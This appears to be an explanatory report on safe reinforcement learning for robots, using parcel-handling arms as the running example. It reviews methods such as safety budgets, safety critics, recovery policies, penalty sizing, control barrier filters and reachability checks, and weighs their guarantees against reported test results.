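The tests with unknown objects are closer to parcel work. A simulated arm had to push its way across a table between containers that looked identical but had different centres of mass and weights, from 0.25 to 5 kilograms. Tipping a container by more than 18 degrees counted as unsafe, since the contents might spill.

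The arm learned about each container by touching it and measuring how far the container tipped. A separate Gaussian process for each container modeled tipping as a function of the arm's position relative to that container, so the measurements remained useful after the container moved. The arm then made only movements that were acceptable for every container.

The tipping angle alone would have been a poor safety margin, because it stays at 0 until the arm touches the container. Shinde and colleagues therefore added a second cost term that rises as the arm gets closer. The total cost then changed more gradually, but they had to know in advance that getting close was dangerous.

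In 55 simulated runs, the arm reached the other side without a violation in 82% and tipped something too far in 4%. When it assumed slightly more uncertainty about its movements, the figures were 76% and 0%. For a version based on GoOSE, they were 36% and 51%.

They then repeated the task with a real arm, using snack cans filled with different amounts of rock and packing foam. A camera measured how far the cans tipped. The arm crossed the table safely in both layouts they describe, while an arm that went straight to its goal knocked cans over. This shows that the method can run on hardware, but two layouts are too few to establish a failure rate.

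Several of the method's simplifications would matter in a pile of parcels. It doesn't properly account for objects pushing each other, which piled parcels do constantly. It can also get stuck. Its computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so twice as many measurements take about eight times as long to process.

### Starting from a cautious policy

The robot can also start with a whole policy that is known to be cautious. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) uses such a policy as a fallback while the robot learns a better one. Designers can train the cautious policy in a simulator or on existing records.

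The SOOPER algorithm limits the total harm allowed in each episode. Before each action, it adds the harm so far to a pessimistic forecast of the harm that will follow if the robot takes the action and then switches to the cautious policy. If the total reaches the limit, the robot switches to the cautious policy immediately.

Suppose an arm may damage two parcels per episode and has already damaged one. It wants to try a faster swing. If the forecast is 0.4 more damaged parcels, the total is 1.4 and the arm may try the swing. If the forecast is 1.2, the total is 2.2 and the arm has to handle the parcel cautiously. (The algorithm also gives later costs less weight, which this example ignores.)

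The forecast comes from a learned model of how the robot and its surroundings behave. The model adds a penalty wherever its predictions are uncertain, so unfamiliar actions score worse at first. As the robot gathers data, the penalties shrink and the cautious policy takes over less often. The new policy trains inside the model, where its mistakes can't damage anything.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode and the policy approaches the best one that meets that budget. The proof requires a cautious policy that is actually safe and a calibrated model, one whose error bars contain the true value as often as they should.

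Because an expected cost is an average, a budget of two damaged parcels still allows an occasional episode with ten. The proof doesn't guarantee that the robot will avoid every unsafe state, and the researchers list that guarantee as future work. Limiting the average may be acceptable for torn parcels, but it is a poor way to limit injuries.

In simulated tests of SOOPER, the robot started with a cautious policy trained under altered physics and then continued learning under the correct physics. SOOPER was the only tested method that stayed within the safety limit on all five tasks. It also did so on a balancing task where the robot saw only small greyscale images.

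The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The car started with a policy from a simulator and continued learning on the real track. Over five repetitions, its reward roughly doubled, and the reported average penalty for unsafe behaviour stayed within the limit throughout.

The car's model was a group of neural networks, and the algorithm treated disagreement between them as a measure of uncertainty. This worked on the track, but the networks could agree and still all be wrong. If their training data included no bursting cans, they might all predict with high confidence that a can would hold.

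### Checking a policy against several models

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee et al., 2026) replaces the single pessimistic forecast with a set of possible models. Each model describes a different way the robot might behave, given what is known so far. The robot may use a policy only if the predicted cost stays below the limit in every model.

For example, one model of a parcel arm might include a slippery box, another a heavy one and a third a box with its weight at one end. The algorithm rejects a fast swing that works in the first two models but drops the box in the third. As real measurements come in, the algorithm adjusts the models to rule out behaviour that no longer fits the data, which usually allows more policies.

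The algorithm also requires each new policy to visit states where the models are uncertain enough that visiting them provides useful information. Once no safe policy can meet this requirement, exploration ends and the robot uses the best safe policy it has found.

The proof requires at least one model to be close to the truth. The algorithm lowers the cost limit slightly to cover the difference between that model and the truth. The number of models needed can grow very quickly with the number of measurements that describe the robot's state. If one random guess in ten is close enough for a single measurement, only one in 100,000 is close enough for all five when there are five measurements. It would then take about 300,000 models to be 95% sure of including a good one.

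The simulated experiments used 30 models, which would give the same confidence only if about one model in ten were close to the truth. Vignola and colleagues describe their bound as a conservative worst case and report that far fewer models than it requires were enough in practice.

They tested the method on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a moving cart. Over five repetitions, it stayed within the limit on both. A version that checked only the average prediction broke the limit on both tasks, and one that drew new models after each update went slightly over it on the cart task.

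They also used a real race car, with a model trained beforehand on recordings of real driving. Cost was the kinetic energy the car lost by hitting the obstacle, so a light bump would count for little. In three repetitions, the car earned more reward than its starting policy and stayed within the cost limit. The version that checked only the average prediction had higher costs. As in the SOOPER test, the car used neural networks, so the guarantee for Gaussian processes doesn't apply directly.

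The method also needs a starting model with a known maximum error, and at least one policy that is safe under every model within that error.

### What could a parcel cell supply?

A parcel cell could easily supply a safe starting point for familiar parcels. An arm that already works there has a long record with its current speeds, suction levels and policy, though not with new types of parcel. If it has lifted 3,000 boxes of one type without damage, the damage rate at those settings is probably below one in 1,000. This is weaker than the certainty SafeMDP assumes for its starting states, but operators could probably accept it for ordinary goods.

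Smoothness is a realistic assumption for the movement of the arm itself. In the earlier example of an arm swinging towards a steel post, the stopping distance from speed *v* was *v*²/10 metres. Up to 2 metres per second, this distance grows by at most 0.4 metres for each additional metre per second. Engineers can calculate this Lipschitz constant of 0.4 without any trials. If the arm is 30 centimetres from the post and moving at 1 metre per second, it needs 10 centimetres to stop and has 20 to spare. Engineers can therefore certify speeds up to 1.5 metres per second, a little below the true limit of about 1.7.

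Packaging is less predictable. Cardboard may spring back until it suddenly creases, and a small cut in thin plastic can quickly become a long tear. The smoothness assumption also fails between parcels that look identical but have different contents.

Sensors can measure how close a parcel is to some kinds of damage. Pressure sensors in the suction cups could detect a seal starting to leak before the box falls, and a camera could measure how far a tall box tilts. A camera that only detects torn or crushed parcels is much less useful here, because the damage has already happened. The cell may have no way to measure how close a glass inside a closed box is to breaking.

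Time is another constraint. Shinde and colleagues' arm could nudge each container repeatedly to learn how it behaved, but an arm that lifts a parcel every four seconds usually handles each one only once. It could apply measurements from one parcel to others of the same type, if somebody has grouped them correctly.

A large fleet could help calibrate a model, because engineers can compare millions of predictions with what happened. But the overall score can be good even when the predictions for rare parcels are bad. Suppose the error bars should contain the true value 95% of the time, but never do for a type that makes up one in 1,000 parcels. The overall figure falls only from 95% to about 94.9%. Engineers would have to check that type separately, and they may not know it exists.

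In the example with ten handling settings, the cell could provide one harmless setting as a safe start, but safety would not vary smoothly between settings, and there would be no safety margin to measure. The arm would have to learn about the other nine settings by elimination.

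## Can a robot learn to predict failures from the ones it has had?

A robot can learn to predict failures that resemble ones it has already had or that someone has recorded for it. The methods need little prior knowledge, and the simplest need only a signal when something goes wrong. All of these methods can reduce failures during training, but they can't prevent the earliest ones. Their predictions are least reliable for parcels unlike any in the data.

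Elimination treats each setting separately, so the arm has to damage a parcel to rule out each harmful setting. A neural network that predicts failures can apply what it learns from one torn bag to similar bags and movements.

### A budget that holds on average

Many of these methods start from the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost signal to the ordinary decision process. The designers choose a budget *d*, and the learner looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy

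expected value of (*c*₀ + *c*₁ + *c*₂ + …) ≤ *d*

where *c*₀ is the cost of the first step, *c*₁ of the next, and so on. For the parcel arm, the cost could be 1 whenever the camera detects a damaged parcel and 0 otherwise.

Like SOOPER's budget, this one limits the average over runs. If the budget allows two damaged parcels per run of 1,000 lifts, a policy that damages none in 19 runs and 40 in the twentieth meets it exactly.

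The learner may go over budget while it searches for such a policy. A common technique subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and raises λ for as long as the policy is over budget. Suppose rough handling saves time worth 4.5 points per damaged parcel, and the arm damages 12 parcels per run, which is 10 over budget. If λ starts at 0 and rises by 0.1 for each parcel over budget, it rises by 1 per run. Rough handling still earns more than gentle handling until λ passes 4.5, which takes five runs and 60 damaged parcels.

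*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) observes that methods of this kind generally don't guarantee that the robot stays within its limit while it learns. The paper also describes a different limit, on the probability that anything goes wrong during a run. A robot can do well on one limit and badly on the other. An arm that damages exactly one parcel in every run meets an average limit of two per run, even though the probability of damage in a run is 100%. If an arm instead ruins 300 parcels in one run out of 100, that probability is only 1%, but the average is three damaged parcels per run. The limit on probability seems better for injuries.

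### What a safety critic estimates

A safety critic is a learned model that estimates how likely an action is to lead to failure later. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, use a version in which a failure ends the episode. The critic's estimate *Q* for taking action *a* in state *s* should satisfy

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *c* + (1 − *c*) · γ · average of *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)

Here *c* is 1 if the state is a failure and 0 if it isn't, *s′* is the next state, and *a′* is the action the robot's current policy chooses in *s′*. The discount factor γ applies to failures and is separate from the one on rewards. If γ is 1, *Q* is the probability that the robot will ever fail in that episode.

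After each step, the program compares the two sides of the equation and adjusts the network to bring them closer. As with the barrier function, this carries information about failures back to earlier actions. If γ is 0.8, an arm touching the steel post has a score of 1, and a state from which the arm is certain to hit the post on the next step has a score of 0.8. If speeding up leads to that state half the time and to complete safety otherwise, its score is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.32. If slowing down leads there only one time in ten, its score is about 0.06. A threshold of 0.3 would block speeding up and allow slowing down.

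The discount and the threshold determine how early the robot gets a warning. In one of Thananjeyan and colleagues' navigation tasks, they used a discount of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.3, so the critic would block an inevitable collision up to five steps ahead. In a maze, they used 0.5 and 0.15, which gives only two steps. A higher discount gives earlier warnings, but they found that too high a discount spreads the risk over so many states that the critic can barely distinguish safe ones from unsafe ones.

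The estimate also depends on the robot's current skill. A state that a good policy could handle easily gets a high risk estimate while the robot is still clumsy. If the critic then keeps the robot out of that state, the robot may never get the practice it needs to handle it safely.

### Overestimating the risk on purpose

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) trains a critic to overestimate risk, because one that underestimates it lets the robot take dangerous actions. The method adds one term to the usual training that raises the risk estimates for actions the current policy would choose, and another that lowers them for actions already in the data. The two terms roughly cancel for familiar actions. If an arm has always lifted a certain box slowly and its policy now favours a fast lift, the fast lift gets a higher risk estimate.

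The robot draws a possible action from its policy and checks it against a threshold:

threshold = (1 − γ) · (χ − *F*)

where χ is the highest acceptable probability of failure per episode and *F* is the failure rate in the previous batch of episodes. With γ at 0.99, a limit of 3% and a recent failure rate of 1%, the threshold is 0.0002. If the robot has recently failed in 5% of episodes, the threshold is negative and no estimated probability can pass. The program therefore draws at most 100 actions, and if none passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate. Without this rule, a critic that greatly overestimated the risk could stop the robot altogether. With it, the robot sometimes takes actions that the critic has rejected, especially early in training.

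Bharadhwaj and colleagues also limit how much the policy can change in each update, and they prove an upper bound on the new policy's probability of failure. But with their experimental settings, one error term in that bound can reach about 2,800, and a probability can't exceed 1. The critic's overestimation lowers the bound, but by at most about 200, because they cap the critic's values at 1. In the worst case, the theorem therefore gives no useful protection, and the case for the method depends on its tests.

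The experiments used five simulated tasks. A point-shaped robot and a car each had to cross a maze without staying too long in traps. In one task, a robot arm had to push a block 10 centimetres tall and 5 centimetres wide across a table without toppling it. In another, it had to push the block without moving it out of a marked area. A four-legged robot had to walk without falling. The only safety information was a signal that the robot had failed.

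The comparison methods included ordinary reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning with a penalty of 10 for each failure, and constrained policy optimization (CPO), an established method for keeping unwanted outcomes within a set limit. Another method used 20 critics and treated disagreement between them as uncertainty. Bharadhwaj and colleagues claim up to 50% fewer failures than earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better task performance. CPO and the 20-critic method also got close to zero failures eventually, so the conservative critic's main advantage was getting there sooner.

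The robots still failed quite often at first, even when the researchers set the acceptable probability of failure to zero, because the critic had no basis for predicting failures until its training data included some. The average failure rate fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes.

### A second policy for dangerous moments

A critic can block an action without offering a good alternative. Thananjeyan and colleagues' Recovery RL adds a recovery policy that takes over whenever the critic's risk estimate for the proposed action exceeds the threshold. The task policy is trained only to earn reward, and the recovery policy only to reduce the predicted risk. If an arm's suction is failing, for example, the recovery policy might stop the arm moving towards the conveyor and lower the box back onto the pile.

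Training can mislead the task policy when the policy proposes one action but the robot carries out another. The program therefore records the result as if the proposed action had caused it. The task policy then learns that proposing a dangerous swing leads to a slow detour, so it can learn to propose something else. Without this change to the records, the robot rarely completed its task.

Recovery RL begins with examples of failure that people have collected deliberately. In the navigation tasks, the researchers placed the robot at various points and steered it into the nearest obstacle. In the object extraction task, an arm had to lift a red block out from among others without tilting any of them by 15 degrees or more. To produce failures, the researchers guided the arm towards the red block and added random movements when it got close. The resulting data contained 20,000 steps, of which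 363 involved a violation.

Performance became much worse without this early data, but dropped much less when the critic and recovery policy stopped updating during the task. In the object extraction task, 1,000 steps of early data were enough for good results. That smaller set would contain only about 18 violations if they were as common as in the full set.

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with five earlier safety methods on six simulated tasks. Their main measure was the number of successes divided by the number of violations, with 1 added to each to avoid dividing by zero. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method. This ratio doesn't show the amount of harm, since 1,000 successes with 100 violations scores nearly the same as 100 successes with 10. However, in object extraction, the best version of Recovery RL also had the fewest violations and the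 most successes.

That version used a learned model to predict the results of several possible recovery movements before choosing one. A simpler version, which chose a movement directly, did much worse when the arm had to handle objects. It is apparently easier to predict that a block will fall than to work out how to stop it.

Over 95% of the violations that remained in object extraction happened when the recovery policy was already in control. The critic had detected the danger, but too late or without enough information to avoid it. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the robot could call a person in such cases. This might work for a robot that can pause safely, but a person probably couldn't react in time to save a falling box.

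The researchers also tested Recovery RL on a da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with delicate arms, which had to reach a target without touching plastic obstacles. The method had 6,000 steps of earlier data, 649 of them with violations. Over three repetitions, its ratio of successes to violations was about three times that of the next best method. None of its violations happened while the recovery policy was in control. The critic, which worked from small camera images, had judged the actions safe, so the recovery policy did not take over.

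### How large should the penalty be?

Designers can also leave out the separate cost and the critic and subtract points from the reward for each failure, but the number of points is hard to choose.

Suppose a parcel arm has three possible states: holding a parcel, having delivered it, or having dropped it. An attempt to place the parcel carefully works one time in ten and otherwise leaves the arm holding it. Each attempt scores −1, whether or not it works. The arm can also let go, which drops the parcel and ends the episode. Careful placement takes ten attempts on average, so its expected total is −10. If the penalty for a drop is 5 points, letting go is the best policy. Careful placement is the best policy only if the penalty is more than 10 points.

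A very large penalty would also produce careful handling, but it can make learning slower. *ROSARL* (2023) therefore looks for the smallest penalty that is enough. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, propose

penalty = (*R*_max − *R*_min) · *D*/*C*

or the size of the worst ordinary reward, if that is larger. *R*_max and *R*_min are the highest and lowest rewards. *D* is the longest time, on average, that any policy takes to finish. *C* measures how much the robot's choices affect whether it finishes safely. It is the smallest difference that switching between two policies makes to the chance of a safe ending, measured from the state where the switch matters most.

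In the three-state example, *D* is 10 and *C* is 1. The lowest reward is −1 and the highest is 0, which the arm gets after the episode ends. The formula gives a penalty of 10, at which careful placement and letting go are equally good. Even a slightly higher penalty makes careful placement the better choice.

The formula can provide a sufficient penalty, but not always the smallest one, although Nangue Tasse and colleagues claim that any smaller penalty always makes the best policy unsafe. Suppose a successful placement earns 5 points instead of losing 1. The careful policy then totals −4 on average, so any penalty above 4 is enough, while the formula gives 60.

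The robot can't calculate *D* and *C* without knowing how its surroundings behave. The program instead sets the penalty to the difference between the highest and lowest values the robot has predicted so far for any state. If the robot keeps failing, it predicts lower values and the penalty grows. But the penalty starts at zero, so the robot has little reason to avoid its first failures.

The method also requires every failure to end the episode. It treats all failures as equally bad, so an arm trained this way would get the same penalty for tearing a bag as for hitting a person. The researchers suggest giving failures different weights in future work.

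### Tests in Safety Gym

Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested their penalty in Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments that OpenAI introduced in 2019. In a typical task, a simple robot must reach a series of goals on a flat surface while avoiding hazards. The software records safety violations separately from reward, so researchers can see whether a robot earned its reward by taking risks.

The researchers made one of the standard tasks harder by ending the episode at any collision. Over ten repetitions, ordinary reinforcement learning, CPO and a method with an adjustable weight on safety violations all earned high rewards but kept colliding fairly often, even though the last two had a limit of zero violations. The version with the learned penalty failed much less often but earned less reward, partly because it took longer routes around the hazards.

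Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University also used Safety Gym to test the robust cross-entropy method, which they developed as part of a project on warehouse robots. The method combines a learned model of the robot's surroundings with explicit safety limits. Cross-entropy planners generate many possible sequences of actions, score them, and then generate more sequences similar to the best ones. Planning with a model lets the robot reject some bad actions without trying them.

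Carnegie Mellon University's *Robots Can Learn To Safely Navigate Warehouses* reports that its method led to far fewer violations than leading alternatives and needed several orders of magnitude less experience than constrained methods without a model. The article is the university's own summary and gives no violation counts. The same project tested path-planning software on a real robot but ran the safety comparison in simulation.

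Results from different Safety Gym studies are hard to compare because researchers often change the rules. A collision ended the episode in the *ROSARL* test, while Bharadhwaj and colleagues' car, also from Safety Gym, could spend 25 time steps in traps before it failed. Safety Gym also mainly tests navigation, so it can help show whether a mobile robot will drive around a stack of cages, but not whether a robot will crush a cardboard box.

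### Staying within the limit throughout training

Mestres and colleagues' method, robust safe gradient flow, addresses the problem that a robot may break its limit before it finds a good policy. At each update, it starts with the change that would improve the reward fastest. It then finds the closest change ξ that satisfies

α*V* + *g* · ξ + (β/2)|ξ|² ≤ 0

*V* is how far the current policy is above its safety limit, so it is negative for a safe policy. *g* shows how *V* responds to small changes in the policy, and the designers choose α and β. The last term adds a margin for error because the effect of a large change is harder to predict.

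Suppose the limit on failures is 5% and the current policy fails 3% of the time, so *V* is −0.02. With α at 1 and a step size of 0.1, one update can use up at most a tenth of the margin, so the failure rate can rise to at most 3.2%. If the policy starts above the limit, each update has to remove at least a tenth of the remaining excess, so at most about a tenth of the original excess is left after 22 updates.

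These figures are calculated as if the robot knew *V* and *g* exactly, but it has to estimate them from trial runs. Mestres and colleagues prove that if the first policy is safe, then with high probability every policy over a chosen number of updates stays within the limit plus a margin for estimation errors. The guarantee applies to each policy's expected cost, so individual runs can still fail.

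The proof can require an enormous number of trial runs. For a policy with 100,000 adjustable numbers, an allowed error of 0.1 and a 95% chance that the guarantee holds over 1,000 updates, the formula requires about 460 million runs per update, even if no component of any gradient sample is larger than 1. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments didn't meet this requirement or some of the others. They also say that the robots were safer in practice than the guarantee suggests.

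Policies trained in simulation for a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone were used on the real machines without further training. The humanoid had to walk without leaning too far, squat without lowering its body below 40 centimetres, and crawl with its head and body no higher than 20 centimetres. The drone had to fly to changing targets while obstacles moved around it, some straight towards it.

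The researchers measured how well the robots learned and how often a training episode included a violation. They compared their method with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that SUPSI used for its sorting module. On all three tasks, the humanoid broke its limits less often with the new method than with ordinary PPO. On the squatting task, the new method was also safer than CPO and a version of PPO with an adjustable penalty for violations. PPO with a fixed penalty did about as well as the new method if the penalty was the right size, but that size depended heavily on the task.

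The real drone avoided the obstacles and stayed inside its arena, which shows that the policy can work on hardware. But all the learning, and all the violations during training, happened in simulation. The robots also had more than a failure signal to learn from, because their designers had defined the safe heights and angles beforehand and a training signal increased as a robot approached a limit. Learning tended to stall when the constraint was on the probability of any violation, which relies on a rarer signal.

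A parcel arm's existing policy could serve as the safe first policy, but measuring small changes in damage would be much harder. If the arm damages 3% of parcels, estimating that rate with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes about 29,000 lifts and 870 damaged parcels. Repeating this measurement for every update would damage far more parcels than the updates could save, unless the arm trained in a simulator that represented damage accurately.

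### A critic for the parcel arm

In the example with ten handling settings, each lift is an episode of its own, so the critic only has to estimate the damage rate of each setting. Suppose the arm already knows one harmless setting, and the operator blocks any setting with an estimated rate above 5%. A simple critic could start every other setting at 4%, using the formula

estimated rate = (damaged parcels + 1)/(lifts + 25)

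If a harmful setting damages a parcel on its tenth lift, the estimate rises to 2/35, or about 5.7%, and the critic blocks the setting. If the first damage comes on the twentieth lift, the estimate is only 4.4%, and the arm keeps using the setting until it has damaged at least one more parcel.

Now suppose a more cautious designer replaces the 25 with 10, so every untried setting starts at 10%. The critic blocks all nine, and the arm keeps using the setting it has already tried. It never damages a parcel, but it also never learns that seven of the nine are harmless, because it collects no data that could lower their estimates. Raising the threshold to 15% would let the arm try them, but it would also let the arm keep using settings that damage one parcel in ten.

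A real critic would be a neural network that compares parcels by their images, size and material. It could learn that strong suction tears thin plastic and apply this to a bag it hasn't seen. But it could also treat a new kind of film as ordinary plastic and underestimate the risk of a suction setting that tears it.

Deliberately overestimating risk doesn't solve this problem. Bharadhwaj and colleagues raise the risk estimates for unfamiliar actions, but only in states that are already in the data. If the arm has handled cardboard but never film, the data contains no film states in which to raise an estimate. The network's risk estimate for film then depends on how it happens to generalize from cardboard.

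The critic also can't tell apart parcels that look identical. If one in 50 identical-looking boxes contains glasses and a certain setting always breaks them, the critic will learn that the setting has a risk of at most 2% for each of the 50 boxes. If the threshold is 5%, the arm will keep using that setting and breaking glasses.

Operators can improve the critic's initial training by breaking test parcels on purpose, much as Thananjeyan and colleagues did with toppled blocks. This is more practical than waiting for rare failures. A few hundred boxes with cheap contents could provide examples of crushing, tearing and dropping without using customers' goods, although people can only stage the failures they think of.

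A small amount of labelled data may help even without staged failures. Bharadhwaj and colleagues gave their car 1,000 examples, labelled by whether the car was in a trap, and its failures during training fell significantly. They also found that a signal for each step spent in a trap helped the critic recognise danger before the car failed. Suction pressure could provide a similar signal for a parcel arm.

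Data from other sites would help most with rare failures. If 50 sites each lift 10,000 parcels a day, damage that affects one lift in 100,000 happens about five times a day across all of them, but only once every ten days at any one site. A new site could start with a critic trained on all these failures. Its operators would still need to check that their suction cups, packaging and mix of parcels are similar, since a critic trained mostly on cardboard boxes could be badly wrong at a site that handles clothes in plastic bags.

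Another method from Carnegie Mellon University is designed to detect such differences while the robot works. The robot uses its sensor readings from the last few seconds or minutes to judge whether its policy still suits the conditions, and updates the policy if it doesn't. The method is intended for situations such as people moving around, faulty sensors and broken robot parts. An arm could plausibly detect a worn suction cup this way, because the same fault affects one lift after another. It would learn much less from recent readings about the contents of the next box.

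## Can a separate safety layer cover hazards that nobody specified?

A separate safety layer enforces only the limits written into it, but a broad limit can prevent harm from causes nobody thought of. An arm that stops whenever anything comes within a metre will stop for an inspector holding a box, even if nobody had considered that situation. The same arm won't stop for liquid seeping out of a parcel, because the leak doesn't break any limit on distance, speed or force.

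The safety layer sits between the policy and the motors. Engineers set its limit before the robot first moves, so it can prevent even the earliest failures, provided the limit covers them. A safety critic, by contrast, has to learn from failures which actions to block.

### How a safety filter works

A safety filter checks each action the policy proposes and replaces it if it would break a stated limit. Many filters use a control barrier function *h*(*x*), which is positive when the state *x* is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. Engineers write this function before training. In Castellano and colleagues' work, the robot instead learns the barrier from damage.

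For a robot near a person, *h* could be the distance between them minus the minimum distance the engineers allow. The filter accepts an action only if

*h*(next) ≥ (1 − α) · *h*(now)

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the remaining margin the robot may use in one step.

Suppose a person is 1.0 metre beyond the minimum distance and α is 0.2. At least 0.8 metres of that margin must remain after the next step. If the policy proposes moving 0.5 metres closer, the filter shortens the movement to 0.2 metres, but it would leave a movement of 0.1 metres unchanged. At least 0.64 metres must remain after the second step, about 0.51 after the third and about 0.11 after the tenth, so the robot slows down as it approaches and never uses up the whole margin.

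If the robot is already 10 centimetres too close, *h* is −0.1 and has to rise to at least −0.08, so the filter makes the robot back away.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the filter as a search for the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed. If the policy proposes moving 0.5 metres towards a wall and 0.3 metres along it, the filter cuts only the movement towards the wall. The robot can keep learning its task with most of its actions unchanged.

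The condition works only if the robot always has an action that satisfies it. Suppose the person in the example steps 0.3 metres closer while the robot is deciding. The robot has to retreat 0.1 metres to keep the required 0.8. If a rack blocks its retreat, no action satisfies the condition. Engineers therefore have to allow for the person's speed when they write *h*.

They also have to allow for the robot's momentum. In the steel-post example, if *h* measured only distance, it would still be positive 30 centimetres from the post, even when the arm is moving at 2 metres per second and can no longer stop in time. If the stopping distance is subtracted, *h* at 30 centimetres is 0.2 at 1 metre per second and −0.1 at 2 metres per second.

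### Taking the filter away after training

Engineers can use a filter only during training and hope that the policy learns to stay within the limit on its own. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) tried this in *CBF-RL* with a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. They supplied the function *h*, the distance to the nearest obstacle or wall, and a rule for which direction increases it.

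During training, the filter corrected each unsafe action before the robot carried it out. The policy lost reward for each proposed action that needed correcting, and lost more if the correction was large. The researchers then tested each policy in 1,000 random layouts.

The policy trained with both the filter and the penalty succeeded in 99.0% of tests with the filter running and 92.7% without it. A policy trained with the filter but not the penalty succeeded in 98.8% of tests with the filter running but only 38.7% without it, which is worse than the 51.4% for a policy that had never had a filter. A policy can apparently learn to rely on the filter's corrections.

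These are success rates, so they don't show exactly how many runs ended in a collision. The researchers do report that filtering prevented violations during training.

Yang and colleagues also trained a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation, then tested the physical robot without a filter because its position estimates are noisy and its computing power is limited. The robot walked around obstacles even when its commands would have sent it into them, and climbed steps 30 centimetres high that a policy trained without the method could not climb. Leaving out the filter may be reasonable for a humanoid learning to walk, but the fall from 99.0% to 92.7% is a good reason to keep one running near people.

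### Allowing only safe actions

ATACOM, a method that researchers in Germany and Britain introduced in 2021, changes the set of available actions so that every action keeps to the limits. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), which ATACOM's developers wrote, compares this to moving on a sphere, where a point stays on the surface if its velocity always follows it.

For example, suppose a joint may turn to at most 90 degrees and is now at 80. The program adds a second quantity, the remaining 10 degrees of slack, and allows only movements that keep the sum of the angle and the slack at 90. Movements towards the limit shrink as the slack approaches zero, so the joint can't pass 90 degrees.

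Engineers have to give ATACOM the limits as formulas and a model of how the robot responds to commands. The limits have to depend on things the robot controls, such as its joint angles. When obstacles move by themselves, ATACOM can keep each step safe but not the whole run. The developers give the example of prey that avoids every predator individually and still gets trapped by the group. A mobile robot could similarly avoid each of three carts and end up boxed in by them.

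Another drawback of the original method was that, near a limit, it weakened movements away from the limit as well as towards it, so the robot was slow to leave. Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026) corrected this in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their version calculates which limits an action would bring the robot closer to and adjusts the action only for those limits.

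The new method was tested in simulation on air hockey, with a full robot arm and a simpler flat one, and on a drone that had to follow a target around a pillar. Each experiment had 15 repetitions. The robots learned faster than with the original method. Violations were close to zero for both versions, though the new one had somewhat more early in training.

Some violations remained. The large arm sometimes slightly exceeded a limit when it moved fast, because the model left out its motor torques and low-level controller. According to Robohub, violations also occur because a digital controller acts in small steps, while the mathematics assumes continuous motion. If the limit is a tabletop, a margin of a few millimetres would cover errors of this size.

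Magliano and colleagues also tested versions that learn the limits from data. One became safer mainly when they removed an initial phase in which the robot moved without constraints. A layer that has to learn its limits has the same difficulty with early failures as a safety critic.

### Asking a simulator

In *Model-free Safe Control for Zero-Violation Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, He and Liu present the implicit safe set algorithm, which needs no formula for how the robot moves. It uses a simulator to predict what each possible action would do. If the policy's action is unsafe, the algorithm searches outward from it in several directions, taking larger and larger steps until it finds safe actions. It then narrows down the boundary between safe and unsafe actions by repeated halving and chooses the safe action closest to the original.

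The user still writes the safety limit and supplies the robot's top speed and braking ability. The algorithm adds the speed of approach to the limit. In its simplest form, with the sign turned so that positive means safe, the function is

*h* = (distance − minimum distance) − *k* · (speed of approach)

and the design rule requires *k* to be at least the top speed divided by the strongest braking. For a top speed of 2 metres per second and braking of 5 metres per second squared, *k* is 0.4. The robot must then have 0.8 metres to spare at 2 metres per second, although it could stop in 0.4. This form of the rule is cautious, but it ensures that the robot can always brake in time.

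In Safety Gym, the simulated tasks described earlier, the algorithm had no violations in any experiment. The experiments included a four-legged robot with 12 controls and a simple wheeled robot that moved to a goal or pushed a box. The robots earned about 95% as much reward as they did with other safe learning methods. Two of those methods, including constrained policy optimization, kept exceeding the safety limit, which the researchers had set to zero.

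The robot moved in the same simulator that the filter used to make predictions, so those predictions were exact. A warehouse robot's simulator would have errors. The proof also requires that the robot move on a flat surface and that at most one obstacle be dangerous at any moment. Two workers approaching a robot from opposite sides would break the second condition, though Zhao and colleagues consider both conditions easy to meet.

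### Planning to stop

Selim, Alanwar and colleagues (2022) base the safety check in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis* on recorded movement instead of a formula or simulator. They record a robot moving at random in an empty space for 500 time steps. From this data, the program calculates everywhere the robot might be after each step of a plan, given a stated limit on how much its movement can vary.

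If any of those places overlaps an obstacle, the program adjusts the plan to move them clear. Every plan must also end with the robot standing still. If the program can't find a new safe plan in time, the robot carries out the rest of the old one and stops. A robot that starts with a safe plan therefore always has one, which can be proved simply by induction.

In tests of the method on four simulated robots, none collided. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the collision rates were 48% for a small wheeled robot, 59% for a drone, 11.4% for a point-shaped robot and 63% for a six-rotor drone in wind. The wheeled robot reached its goal in 57% of runs with the method and 42% without it. The protected robot never crashed, so it must have run out of time in the other 43% of its runs.

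The guarantee requires the robot to sense every obstacle immediately and accurately, and the tests used only stationary obstacles. The recordings must also match the robot's later behaviour. If engineers recorded the robot while it was empty, it may take longer to stop when it carries 30 kilograms of parcels. The program would then underestimate the range of places the robot could reach, and its proof would no longer apply.

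### Zero violations of the written limits

When researchers report zero violations, they mean that the robot stayed within the limits set in the software. In Zhao and colleagues' pushing task, the limit covered marked circles on the floor, so the robot could have slammed into the box it was pushing without adding to the count. Selim and colleagues counted collisions, so a drone that flew within a centimetre of a wall was as safe by their measure as one that kept a metre away.

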